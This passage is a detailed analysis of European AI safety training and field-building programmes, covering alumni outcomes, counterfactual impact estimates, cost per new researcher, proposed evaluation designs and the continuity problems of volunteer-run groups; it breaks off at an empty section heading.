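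Somebody who works with ML4Good also questioned whether an average is the right measure. They thought a camp is mostly for its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. If so, a donor could learn more from a few named alumni than from a percentage. But the donor would need to know that ML4Good had chosen the three before the camp, or at least before it saw how they turned out, because any group of 300 motivated people will contain some who do well.

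### AI Safety Camp's alumni

Arb searched for publications by everyone it could identify from the three camps of 2020 to 2022, including people who would not answer a survey. Of these 101 participants, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had a publication. For 21 of them, the first publication came after the camp and was unrelated to their camp project.

However, publication records are a poor substitute for data on jobs. A participant who now advises a ministry may never publish anything, and someone who publishes on image recognition may have no interest in safety. Arb also did not judge the quality of the work.

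The alumni Arb names had gone to quite different places by early 2024. Gavin Leech, whom Arb considered typical of the researchers the camp produces, was doing a doctorate in AI at the University of Bristol. Lucius Bushnaq had joined Apollo Research, Fabien Roger was at Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen was at the research group EleutherAI. Michael Pokorny, a software engineer at Google before the camp, had moved to a safety team at OpenAI, though Arb thought the camp had played a smaller part in his career.

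Leech is also one of Arb's founders. Sam Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that Arb's directors, Yagudin and Leech, are both camp alumni with friends in the community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. This calls for some caution about the choice of examples, but less about the count of publications, which other people could repeat.

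The clearest cluster of alumni is at Apollo Research in London. In early 2024 the camp's organisers counted six there, including both co-founders. The six were only about 2.5% of the camp's alumni at the time. The organisers' records had omitted some of them until Bushnaq pointed this out, so an employer list can also miss successes. The camp can fairly claim a connection with an important organisation, but donors can't count on every cohort to produce such a connection.

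Of the 20 people who answered the survey's question about later applications, 14 had mentioned their camp project, and two of them thought it had been crucial for getting a grant or a safety job. For most of the others, it was presumably one of several items on their CV.

### What BlueDot found two years later

Few of the European programmes have published anything as complete as BlueDot's study of its 2022 course, which taught the basics of AI alignment in online discussion groups. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people.

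BlueDot first checked the CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms of the 342 people and found that 18 of them, or 5%, were already in the field. In January 2024 it sent out a survey and searched for each person's LinkedIn page, website and writing, and found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

The increase was therefore 105 people, or 31% of everyone admitted. BlueDot then checked these 105 people's applications. Only 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. The other 85, or 81%, already wanted to enter the field and had some idea of how to do it.

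So the course mostly taught people who were already heading towards work in AI safety. It may still have been valuable, and many of them told BlueDot that it had helped them find a suitable role sooner. How many would have found one without it is a separate question, which reporting only the 123 would have hidden.

BlueDot reports how many newcomers had wanted an AI safety career, but not how many of the people who didn't enter the field had wanted one. If 250 of the 342 had wanted one, about a third of them succeeded, but if only 120 had, about 70% did. Publishing the missing figure would help applicants who are already keen on such a career.

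BlueDot judged its own course, and "signs of AI safety-motivated work" can be interpreted generously. But it counted people with little online presence as outside the field unless they answered the survey. It also calculated the rate from everyone offered a place, although in 2022 it knew little about who attended the sessions. The rate among people who finished the course could well be higher.

More recently, BlueDot has advertised that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many people it counted. The older figure is much more useful, even though it describes a course that BlueDot has since rebuilt.

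Talos's 70% figure could be improved in the same way, since Talos doesn't report how many of its alumni already had a relevant role when they applied. The programme is much longer and more selective than the BlueDot course, so we should expect a higher rate. But without knowing how many fellows already had relevant roles, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from selection.

### Which countries do they work in?

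To measure migration, a programme would need to record where each participant lived beforehand and where they work now. The studies in the table report neither, so the only clues are the employers and people that the studies, Talos and PIBBSS mention.

| Place | Destinations named |
|---|---|
| Brussels | European Commission (ML4Good and Talos), CEPS (Talos) |
| Paris | CeSIA and SaferAI (ML4Good) |
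| Prague | Alignment of Complex Systems group (PIBBSS) |
| Berlin | |
| Zürich | |
| London | AI Security Institute (ML4Good and Talos), Apollo Research (AI Safety Camp) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | MATS and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (ML4Good), Redwood Research and OpenAI (AI Safety Camp) |

MATS also has fellows in London, so an ML4Good alumnus who joined it may have stayed in Europe. The table omits the Future of Life Institute because it is American but employs people to work on EU policy. The empty rows for Berlin and Zürich don't mean that nobody works there. A doctoral student in Zürich who studies how language models work would be a good outcome, but is less likely to appear in an advert than somebody at the European Commission.

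All five researchers Arb names were at employers outside continental Europe. This is weak evidence of a brain drain, because AI Safety Camp takes applicants from anywhere, so an alumnus working in Berkeley may have come from California. Arb also picked these people partly because they had done well, which favours people at the best-known organisations, mostly in the hubs.

Job adverts are another rough guide. If alumni found jobs in the same proportions as in the old count of the 80,000 Hours board, fewer than a third could stay outside San Francisco and London, even if they were willing to work remotely. The actual pattern must be different, because some alumni will turn down jobs in those cities and some employers there won't sponsor a visa.

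Whether alumni stay in Europe probably depends a great deal on their occupation. Talos alumni have trained for European policy work, so they have good reasons to stay on the continent, especially in Brussels. Technical researchers have fewer employers to choose from on the continent. The MATS extension, which gives fellows more time for research, split its 2024 cohort between London, Berkeley and remote work. My guess is too weak to support a funding application, but a programme could easily test whether its technical alumni leave more often than its policy alumni.

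Remote work makes the question harder still. A researcher in Lisbon might work for a Californian nonprofit through an employer of record. A list of employers would place them in California, although they could still run the reading group in Lisbon. Another might work from Warsaw for most of the year and spend the summer in London. Programmes would only need to add two questions to an alumni survey, one asking which country people live in and the other asking which country their employer is based in.

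### People who don't find work in the field

In every study, some participants were not found in relevant work. Talos had 25 alumni outside relevant roles, and BlueDot had admitted 219 people whom it did not find working full-time in AI safety. Of the 18 MATS fellows, about three were doing no safety work five months later. They had already completed the main programme and earned an extension, so most newcomers would probably do worse.

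The sources contain little information about why some alumni don't work in AI safety. In Arb's survey, one of the 24 respondents had left the field and one still hoped to work in it. Another five weren't working in it, even as a side project, and Arb doesn't explain why. They may have been students, lost interest, or applied for jobs without success.

The reasons matter because some of these outcomes are good. A software engineer who spends three months on a camp project and discovers that they dislike research has learned something useful without giving up much. The outcome is worse for an engineer who gives up a job, completes two fellowships and then finds that nobody is hiring. A programme that reports only the share of alumni still in AI safety counts both equally as failures.

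In Clay's data, 72 people (11%) went on to another fellowship, including 12 of the 62 from Talos. This could be an early sign of trouble. Clay found it inefficient because none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the others. A commenter replied that changing careers may take some people three months and others six. Both could be right, and it would help to know how many of the 72 had looked for a job first.

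In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. In all of 2024, 80,000 Hours posted about 1,260 AI-related roles, few of them for beginners. The comparison is crude because the years differ, some jobs never reach the 80,000 Hours job board, and some fellows return to a university or a previous employer. Even so, it seems unlikely that most of this year's fellows could go straight into an advertised AI safety job.

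Published application figures are mostly for places on programmes:

| Programme | Applicants per place |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | Just under 3 |
| ML4Good, a typical regional camp | About 7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 18 |
| Many research fellowships, according to Żurek | More than 33 |

The last row comes from Żurek's unpublished research, which found acceptance rates below 3% at many fellowships. The ratios exaggerate the number of people competing, since keen newcomers apply to several programmes at once. They also don't measure the job market. Thomas-Walters hadn't seen any public test of whether the field lacks good candidates or lacks posts for them. She suggested collecting the number of applicants per hire, how long vacancies stay open, and the reasons employers give when a search fails.

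MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. They therefore hire very selectively and turn away promising candidates. MATS also thinks AI tools are making this worse by raising the standard for new hires. Hiring another bootcamp graduate, however able, doesn't help these organisations unless somebody has time to supervise the graduate. An experienced engineer or manager who needs little supervision has a much better chance of being hired.

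## How many entrants would have come anyway, and what does an extra one cost?

Many of the people these programmes count as successes would have entered AI safety anyway. Arb Research has published the best public estimate of how many entered because of a programme, concluding that 5 to 10% of AI Safety Camp's participants plausibly became researchers because of the camp. No programme on the continent seems to have published a comparison that could test that range.

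The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose 20 people attend a bootcamp and eight of them work in AI safety two years later. If six of the eight would have entered the field anyway, the bootcamp added two people, or 10% of attendees.

### Why a list of alumni overstates the effect

Programmes choose people who are likely to succeed without them. ML4Good's interviewers look for motivation and plans, which also favours the applicants most likely to keep trying if ML4Good turns them down. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey, about 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. They hardly needed persuading, though some might still have failed without MATS, since enthusiasm alone doesn't get anyone an experienced mentor. Similarly, 85 of the 105 newcomers on BlueDot's 2022 course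 already wanted a career in the field when they applied.

Other entrants would have come anyway, but later. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya quotes a grantmaker who would probably have found a way into AI governance eventually, but became useful much faster thanks to a career grant and a fellowship. If a programme gets someone started a year sooner, it adds a year of work rather than a whole career. That year counts as a tenth of an extra entrant if the person has ten useful years ahead, or a fifth if you expect AI to take over the research in five years.

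When several programmes claim the same success, they may all be right. AI Safety Camp lists two founders of Apollo Research among its alumni, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Asya, who funds training programmes at Coefficient Giving, traces his route further back, to a book on superintelligence that somebody gave him in his first week at university and a grant for part-time safety research in 2022. All of these may have been necessary, in which case a donor should add up their costs, because the field had to pay for each one.

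Finally, an entrant may take a post that somebody equally good would have filled. The programme has then changed who does the job without adding to the work done. This must be common in junior research posts, which are few and attract many applicants. The problem is smaller when an entrant founds an organisation, or is a technical specialist who joins the EU's AI Office, which has struggled to find such people. Employers can help distinguish these cases. For example, 80,000 Hours counted 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

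### How Arb Research estimated the camp's effect

The camp's organisers had commissioned the assessment, and they used an early result from it in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, their January 2024 fundraising appeal.

Arb Research first had to decide what to measure. It borrowed an idea from economic models of growth and treated a research field's output as four numbers multiplied together:

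Output = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort is roughly how many hours each person works, and productivity is the quality of what they produce in that time. Allocation is how well the field matches people to projects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Arb argued that a short camp probably can't change these three for long, and that each has a ceiling (nobody can work more than 24 hours a day, for instance). Only the number of researchers can keep growing, so Arb focused on that.

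The argument about ceilings works better over decades than over the next few years. If a field has 1,000 researchers and an allocation of 0.5, raising the allocation to 0.6 increases output as much as adding 200 people. The formula also treats the four numbers as independent, but newcomers take up the time of the few senior people who can supervise them. A large intake could therefore lower productivity while raising headcount.

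To estimate how many people had become researchers because of the camp, Arb used its publication search, which covered 101 participants in the 2020–22 editions, and its survey of 24 alumni. These sources gave four possible answers:

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
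| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Another eight respondents said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Arb considered the 7.9% the most reasonable figure and widened it to a range of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. Holton, the main evaluator, had expected nearly everyone to be heading into the field already, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

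Arb's range is too narrow. With eight people out of 101, chance alone gives a 70% interval of about 5 to 11%, so the range leaves almost no room for mistakes in choosing the eight. Arb could have counted too many people or too few. A participant with no research experience who applies to a research camp is already trying to enter the field, and might have published a year later after joining another programme. If that is true of half of the eight, the share falls to 4%. But Arb's filter also removed people with experience in AI, some of whom the camp may have persuaded to switch to safety, and it would have missed anyone who went into policy and never published.

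### From a percentage to a price

For the cost, Arb Research assumed about 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets, which ran from $60,000 to $300,000.

| Yearly budget | Cost per new researcher if 10% are extra | Cost per new researcher if 5% are extra |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb's summary gives a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, and the organisers quoted the same range in their appeal. This range combines the small budget with the low share and the large budget with the high one. Donors know roughly what budget they are paying for, so the range for that budget is more useful to them. By this method, a camp costs $6,000 to $12,000 per new researcher on a budget of $60,000, and $30,000 to $60,000 on a budget of $300,000. The camp has since had to manage on budgets near the lower end.

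Arb compared the price with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. A grant for learning the necessary skills cost about $53,000 a year, and a grant to a working researcher about $80,000. Even if every training grant had produced a researcher the field would otherwise have lacked, the camp would still look competitive. But a year of full-time study should teach a person far more than a part-time project, and a newcomer may need both.

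Arb next considers whether a donor should create a new researcher for about $40,000 or pay an existing one $80,000 for a year. It doesn't explain why it used $40,000, which is above its middle range. It leaned slightly towards the new researcher, mainly because a university, a company or a government might then pay that person's salary. If the same donor has to pay the salary too, the first year costs $120,000 in total, and the case for the new researcher depends on whether their later projects are better than what the donor would otherwise have funded. Arb accepts that extra researchers achieve little if the field lacks money rather than people.

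### Objections to the assessment

Kwa objected that an assessment commissioned by the camp was not independent, and Ellen called this a valid concern. He said he and Linsefors had asked for neutral research, and that Leech, an Arb director and camp alumnus, had deliberately put Holton, who had no connection with the camp, in charge instead of himself. Yagudin, the other director and also an alumnus, helped write the assessment. Ellen agreed that all this was reason enough to treat the results with some skepticism, and invited readers to look for unsound premises.

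The conflict of interest matters most for the eight people, because Arb had to use judgement to choose them. But Arb published the 1.6% figure, which a flattering report would have left out.

The assessment can't settle Kwa's doubts about the camp's present quality either, because Arb's estimate covers three much smaller editions, held before research leads began proposing the projects. A larger intake may include more people who only want to try research, and newcomers can now enter the field more easily without the camp because they have other remote programmes to choose from.

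Ellen said he would worry if the proportion of participants who publish papers, win grants or find jobs had fallen in later editions, and he encouraged others to check. The 2023 and 2024 camps are now about as far in the past as the earlier ones were when Arb studied them, but nobody seems to have repeated the search.

### A worked example for a bootcamp

The same reasoning works for any programme:

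Cost per additional entrant = cost per place ÷ share of participants who enter because of the programme

At about €30,000 for 20 people, the average that Oliveira gave Gáspár, a place at an ML4Good bootcamp costs €1,500.

| Share who enter because of the camp | Extra entrants per camp | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | €6,000 |
| 10% | 2 | €15,000 |
| 5% | 1 | €30,000 |

The shares are illustrative, not measured. ML4Good's own impact assessment can't be used to estimate the true share because it has no comparison group. The first and last rows differ by only four people in a group of 20, and an organiser who knew all 20 well could easily be wrong about four of them.

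The €30,000 probably leaves out central salaries, and ML4Good had two full-time staff when Oliveira gave the figure. The grant from Good Ventures implies a full cost of roughly €41,000 per camp, or €2,050 per place. If 10% of participants were additional entrants, each additional entrant would cost about €20,500.

These costs also exclude participants' time. Twenty people who each spend about 85 hours on the camp and its preparation spend 1,700 hours in total, roughly a year of full-time work. If 10% of them are extra entrants, that is about five months of other people's time for each one. Most participants presumably enjoyed the camp and learned something, so the time isn't all lost, but a professional who takes unpaid leave also loses income.

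Displacement raises the cost per extra entrant again. If half of the extra entrants take posts that equally good candidates would have filled, the €15,000 in the middle row becomes €30,000. Even that may be cheap compared with a researcher's annual salary. A donor could reasonably support the camps on these numbers, as long as the true share is nearer 5% than 0.5%. At 0.5%, each entrant would cost €300,000.

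### Better ways to find out

The obvious comparison group for participants is the applicants who just missed a place. Suppose a programme scores its applicants and admits the top 20. The person in 20th place is probably no better than the person in 21st, so if applicants just above the cutoff are much more likely than those just below it to work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants and start-up accelerators.

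Thomas-Walters recommends it because most of the data already exist. Programmes have the scores, and an evaluator can look up many people's jobs online without sending a survey. The evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as success, and whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who was admitted. Past applicants gave their details for a different purpose, so a programme may need their consent or a documented legal basis for the study. A tick-box on the application form would solve this for future rounds.

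Small samples are harder to fix. A simple comparison needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who enter the field. ML4Good interviews about 40 people for each camp and admits 20. If it followed everyone it interviewed, it would need 14 or 15 camps, or about a year and a half at its present rate. Following only the ten people just above the admission cutoff and the ten just below it would make the groups more alike but take twice as long. AI Safety Camp interviewed 85 people in 2025 whom it didn't invite, so it would need three or four editions. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

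Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff doesn't measure a camp's effect on its few strongest participants, who may account for most of what it achieves. But Thomas-Walters argues that these people are also the most likely to succeed without help. A donor can therefore use such a comparison to decide whether to pay for a larger camp, but it is weaker evidence on whether to run the camp at all.

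A lottery would give a clearer answer. A programme could admit its ten strongest applicants as usual, then draw lots among the next 20 for the remaining ten places. Those who won a place in the draw and those who didn't would be alike on average, including in ways an application form can't capture. Some people find this unfair to applicants at an important point in their careers, but if the scores in the middle are mostly noise, the usual method is already partly a lottery. The programme can also tell applicants about the draw before they apply.

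Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, opposes it for his own programme. Its mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he fears losing them. He also thinks AI may match people at most work within a few years, so a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm, while the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. His point about mentors is persuasive for MATS but hardly applies to a bootcamp, where the staff choose the participants.

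AIS Collab accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024, which leaves too few rejected applicants for a useful comparison. It could instead randomly assign applicants to start now or in the next round, then compare the two groups just before the second one begins. Nobody would lose a place, but the comparison would only show short-term effects, such as whether people apply for a further programme.

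Surveying participants before and after a course is the easiest way to estimate its effect, but also the weakest. Suppose the share of participants looking for AI safety work rises from 40% to 65%. Some of that rise may be due to this year's constant news coverage of AI. If the share among rejected applicants rises from 40% to 55% over the same months, the course probably accounts for only 10 of the 25 points. Asking both groups the same questions is therefore more important than asking participants many questions.

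Most programmes currently ask only participants what would have happened without the programme, and they ask after it ends. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines very different degrees of confidence, and fewer than half of the alumni replied.

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit, which include Talos, PIBBSS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, had published results from a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. The nearest example she found was from effective altruism more broadly, where Fodor and Tidmarsh compared how people who had attended the movement's regional conferences changed with how people who had not attended changed. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay asked for collaborators to study what fellows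 would have done without the programmes, but no results seem to have followed.

### What the funders know

Coefficient Giving pays for much of this work and has published some evidence for it. Asya reports on a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% of them named a programme or organisation funded by Asya's team among the four most important influences on their careers. People named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%).

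This is good evidence that such influences matter to the people who enter, but it can't be used to work out a success rate or a cost. Some people might also have entered without an influence they considered important. Training programmes appear much lower in the list. Six people named MATS and seven named the Redwood Research bootcamps, one of which was the model for ML4Good. None of the continental programmes is among the common answers, which is unsurprising because most were new or very small in 2023.

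Asya believes that many people now hired for technical or policy work would achieve more by starting or leading programmes that bring in others. Asya's reasoning is that someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on the problem has roughly doubled their own contribution. This holds only if the friend would not have come anyway, and Asya admits to having no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work.

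A recent review by Coefficient Giving of its funding round for career programmes gives a more precise figure of about $5,500 in expected social benefit per dollar, based on estimates for about 85% of the recommended grants by value. The round covered careers in many fields, so the figure is not specific to AI safety. It is also a forecast, which presumably depends on how many people the funder thinks will change career because of a grant.

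According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated the impact of MATS in depth several times but never released the results. He also suggested that AI Safety Camp, the programme with the least money, has the fullest public assessment because it was struggling to raise funds and needed something to show donors, while programmes with a large funder had less reason to commission an assessment.

Coefficient Giving noticed that applicants to its careers round monitored their results in very different ways, and it is considering a project to set common standards. It could begin by asking each training programme it funds to keep rejected applicants' scores and look those people up 18 months later.

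## Why do volunteer-run groups lose continuity?

A programme can only look people up 18 months later if somebody is still there to do it, and volunteer groups often can't count on that. Students graduate, other organisations hire the best organisers, and there is seldom enough money to attract a replacement. The contacts and passwords may leave with the person who had them. A group can survive this if a new leader takes over in time, but in the few cases with a public record, that seems to have depended partly on luck.

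### Why organisers leave

Graduation is the most predictable cause. A student on a two-year master's might take the introductory course in the first year, lead the group in the second and then leave, so the group needs a new leader every year. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe founding a group at the University of British Columbia in Canada during their last year as undergraduates. They knew they would need successors within months, but still struggled to find them. They accepted 32 people onto their first course, and only one participant wanted to facilitate the next.

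Organising also earns less recognition than research. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former leader of Oxford's group describes how it tried to attract technical students who were interested in research. It succeeded, so when it needed a new leader, it had plenty of clever people who thought research was "cooler and higher-status" and few who were good at organising. The former leader was already busy, and took the job because nobody else seemed willing. Most of the work of putting up posters, preparing rooms and writing to the university was then done by the former leader, who felt awkward about giving dull tasks to fellow students.

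Employers also want people who have run something. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* observes that the most impactful careers from these groups have often been those of the organisers, and advises organisers not to give up full-time research for more organising. One commenter regretted much of the time they had spent starting a university club, because they could have used it to build skills for direct work. A capable organiser who follows this advice will leave as soon as a good research post comes up.

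Each departure matters more when the team is small. In Rethink Priorities' *EA groups survey 2020*, the median organiser of an effective altruism group spent 10 hours a month on organising and estimated that the whole group spent 20. The survey covered a pandemic year and a different kind of group, but many AI safety groups are probably similar. An organiser who does half the work is also likely to be the only one who knows which lecturer lends the room and who controls the mailing list.

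### The vacancy at ENAIS

Short contracts make it harder to replace people who leave. In October 2025 ENAIS was looking for an executive director because Gáspár was about to become head of EA UK, a national effective altruism organisation. The ENAIS job was for six months, at 20 to 25 hours a week and €25 to €40 an hour, or roughly €2,200 to €4,300 a month before tax.

The hourly rate was reasonable, equivalent to about €52,000 to €83,000 a year full-time, but ENAIS could promise only half-time work for six months. The contract of a director who started at the beginning of December would have ended in early June, and renewal depended on ENAIS's funding as well as the director's performance. Since the job included fundraising, the director would partly have been raising money for their own salary. Someone with a mortgage and a permanent job would have had good reason not to apply.

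ENAIS did plan for a handover. Gáspár joined the board, which holds monthly calls with the director, and was due to help hire the new director and support them in their first weeks.

Most of the people who would work with the director had other roles too. Lili Csabai handled operations for AIS Collab and was head of operations at both the EA and AI safety groups in Hungary. Kambar Orazbekov was policy lead for ENAIS and for AI Safety Hungary. Evander Hammer volunteered for AIS Collab and organised ML4Good bootcamps. Sharing people costs little, and they can use what they learn in one organisation at another. But if one of them takes a full-time job elsewhere, two or three organisations may need to replace them at the same time.

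It is unclear whether ENAIS appointed a successor. The list of its posts on the Effective Altruism Forum up to late April 2026 contains no announcement, but a small organisation could easily hire somebody without posting about it. The number of posts fell from six between February and July 2025 to one between November and late April. Gáspár had written or co-written most of the earlier posts, so the drop may only reflect the loss of the network's main writer.

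The courses continued. AI Safety Collab had its own operations team under Dennis Howell, and it ran the winter round and then this autumn's pilot fellowship. But money was still short. Two weeks before the winter round's deadline for facilitator applications, someone asked AI Safety Collab whether it paid facilitators. ENAIS replied on 1 January 2026 that it didn't have the funds to pay them in that round.

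### Two full-time staff at ML4Good

Paid posts provide only limited continuity when there are very few of them. In 2025 Oliveira told Gáspár that ML4Good had two full-time staff, herself and Nia, and that everyone else was a contractor. Nia is probably Nia Gardner, who appears as ML4Good's director in *Individual Signatories*, a list of supporters of a call for red lines on AI. ML4Good had planned 12 bootcamps for that year. Oliveira has since left, which removed half of the full-time staff.

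Oliveira's description of the job shows how much can depend on one person. Several camps sometimes ran at once, which was hard to manage. She said she was not naturally very organised and had not found a system or enough support to make up for it, and that this led to mistakes. Her successor would therefore have had to build some of the routines from scratch.

ML4Good still announced ten camps for 2026, so the programme has survived her departure. It had a written curriculum, teachers who trained others, and local partners, none of which depended on one member of staff. Permanent staff probably helped too. Before ML4Good had any, its organisers planned one camp at a time, and Oliveira thought those camps had probably cost more because nobody had set up working routines.

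### Groups that lapsed and groups that survived

Few groups have published an account of a change of leaders, and the most detailed ones come from outside continental Europe.

| Group | What changed | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | Activity stopped after late 2024 | Two students were restarting it in August 2026 |
| Uppsala | The original organiser ran out of time | Inactive in spring 2026 |
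| University of British Columbia | The founders graduated in 2025 | Successors were planning the next year's programme |
| Oxford | The leader handed over after a year | Active in February 2026 |
| Groningen | A later co-director now leads a national organisation | Active in May 2026, three and a half years after it began |

In *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, Hazem and galchen2 (2026) describe reviving a lapsed group. The new group had two organisers, two mentors and a funded place on Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, but about 20 months after the old group was last active, they were still regaining access to its email account, Slack workspace, club page and data. The post doesn't explain why the old group stopped.

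The former leader of the Oxford group, OAISI, thought the handover had gone very well but called this "very lucky", because the group had not prepared for it early enough. OAISI now has a programme manager who works on operations and course design. A student leader with exams can probably leave more of the routine work to the manager.

Groningen is the best continental example. Alexander Müller was already pushing for a national organisation when he was co-director of AISIG. By May 2026 the group's introductory course had run at least nine times and taught more than 100 students. Müller doesn't say when earlier leaders left or how they handed over, but most people who were master's students when the group began in November 2022 should have graduated by now.

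Nobody knows how often groups lapse. The AISafety.com directory rated two of 20 continental university groups as inactive this spring, but it may never have listed groups that closed years ago. Surveys also miss closed groups. *Local EA Group Organizers Survey 2019*, for instance, graphs when groups were founded but includes only those still active at the time of the survey. To calculate a survival rate, someone would need to list every group founded in a given year and check on all of them later.

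### The attempt to found national organisations

A national organisation with paid staff could keep contacts and records while student leaders come and go. The Netherlands has tried hardest to create one, but its first attempt failed because volunteers did not have enough time.

In autumn 2023, student and research groups from five Dutch universities began holding joint meetings with ENAIS and two advocacy organisations. HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, counted 162 people who had completed a local introductory course, including 48 in Delft and 40 in Groningen. The members wanted to try three activities for people who had finished the course, agree on an approach to established academics, and hold a national event for at least 200 people, all by mid-2024. They planned to form small working groups for these tasks. By the second meeting, it was clear that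 nobody had enough time, and they expected to only share information.

In 2025 ENAIS and several Dutch organisers tried to create a paid post. *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*, by Gáspár, Landes and colleagues, invited people to express interest in leading a new organisation, AIS Netherlands. The director would run courses, give career advice and support at least nine local groups. The full-time salary would be €45,000 to €78,000, with the option to work part-time from 20 hours a week.

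But there was no money yet. ENAIS was still talking to funders, and planned either to hold an open hiring round or to help the best candidates apply for grants themselves. This is a reasonable way to start, since funders want to know who will lead a project before they pay for it, but it means candidates have to spend time pursuing a job that may never exist. Gáspár and colleagues proposed to judge the organisation partly by how many people it helped into fellowships or AI safety careers. None of the measures they listed tracked whether the local groups survived.

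An organisation did follow under another name, the Dutch Network for AI Safety. It launched around September 2025 at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*. EA Netherlands co-hosted the event, and 37 people had registered. Howell, ENAIS's head of operations, co-founded the network. It is unclear whether it ever got the full-time director ENAIS had hoped for.

Meanwhile the Groningen students built a second national organisation, Safe AI Netherlands, with chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Müller, lists the Dutch Network for AI Safety among its collaborators. Safe AI Netherlands grew out of a group that already had a course, research supervisors and several years' experience, which may be a sounder basis than a job advert. But Müller was still a master's student in May 2026, so the organisation could soon face the same continuity problem as a student group.

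ENAIS also invited expressions of interest from people who might lead organisations in Belgium (*Executive Director for AIS Brussels*) and France (*Executive Director for AIS France*), again while it was talking to funders. A commenter on *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* suggested contacting the EU Tech Policy fellows, which makes sense because they know the subject and many work in Brussels. However, most of their placements last no more than six months, so they would not stay long as organisers unless they found jobs there.

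This work was meant to make local groups less dependent on individuals, but whether it continued depended on who replaced Gáspár, because ENAIS's October 2025 advert left that decision to the next director.

AI Safety Berlin shows that a city group can last for a while without any of this. When it announced its launch in early 2025, it had no funding and its organisers worked on it in their own time, according to ENAIS's *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (2025). By August 2026 it was advertising an event for about 200 people with a student group from the Hertie School, and warning that it couldn't provide dinner for that many. Its members work in research, policy and field-building, so they don't all finish a degree and move away, which may help the group more than a small grant would.

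### What might help

Organisers broadly agree on what a group should do, but nobody seems to have compared groups that follow the advice with groups that don't.

The easiest step is to let leaders overlap. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends choosing successors well in advance and gradually giving them more responsibility, because they can't learn everything from a document. If a leader serves for one academic year, that means looking for the next one before Christmas. Lucy and Josh suggest talking individually to the most engaged members to see who is interested and suited to the work. They had built a leadership team of 12, so their group could lose two founders and still have people who knew how it worked.

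A written handover also takes little work. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* proposes that every leader leave a record of each role, the group's passwords and assets, and what has worked and failed. It also lists warning signs, such as interested students who can't find out how to apply for a leadership role. Pennsylvania's experience suggests starting with the accounts, which should belong to the group and be accessible to at least two people. New leaders also need to know why the group does things, which a record of past failures can help explain. Oxford's former leader largely repeated the previous year's plan without questioning it, and later thought this was a mistake.

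Paying an organiser is the most expensive remedy, and ENAIS's vacancy shows why a small amount of money may not be enough. If a funder could afford only one improvement, a two-year contract would probably improve continuity more than a higher hourly rate, because the director could spend the first year working instead of looking for the next grant.

Shared administration reduces the work for each local organiser. AIS Collab already handles applications and scheduling for its groups. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative offers more help to new groups that look especially promising. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) offer to do some of the organising themselves or find volunteers from other groups to do it. This could get a group through a difficult first term, but a group that relies on it may have nobody who can run the course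 alone when the help stops. The central team can also run short of people or money. AI Safety Camp, for example, nearly ended in 2024 for lack of funding.

Professors and permanent lecturers usually stay at a university much longer than students. A co-founder of a new group in Buenos Aires, commenting on *AI Safety University Organizing*, describes a faculty member who sent emails on the group's behalf, vouched for it and attended most of its sessions. At Pennsylvania, a university research centre ran its own AI safety reading group this summer while the student group was just restarting. Hazem and galchen2 note that few undergraduates took part. A university sponsor could at least keep a copy of the passwords and introduce next year's students to each other, though neither case shows that a sponsor keeps a student group going.

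Official status might have similar benefits. Lucy and Josh avoided registering as a university club because of the paperwork, and then struggled all year to find rooms. A group like Groningen's may prefer to stay independent, but it can still ask a lecturer to keep its records.

### When leaving is a success

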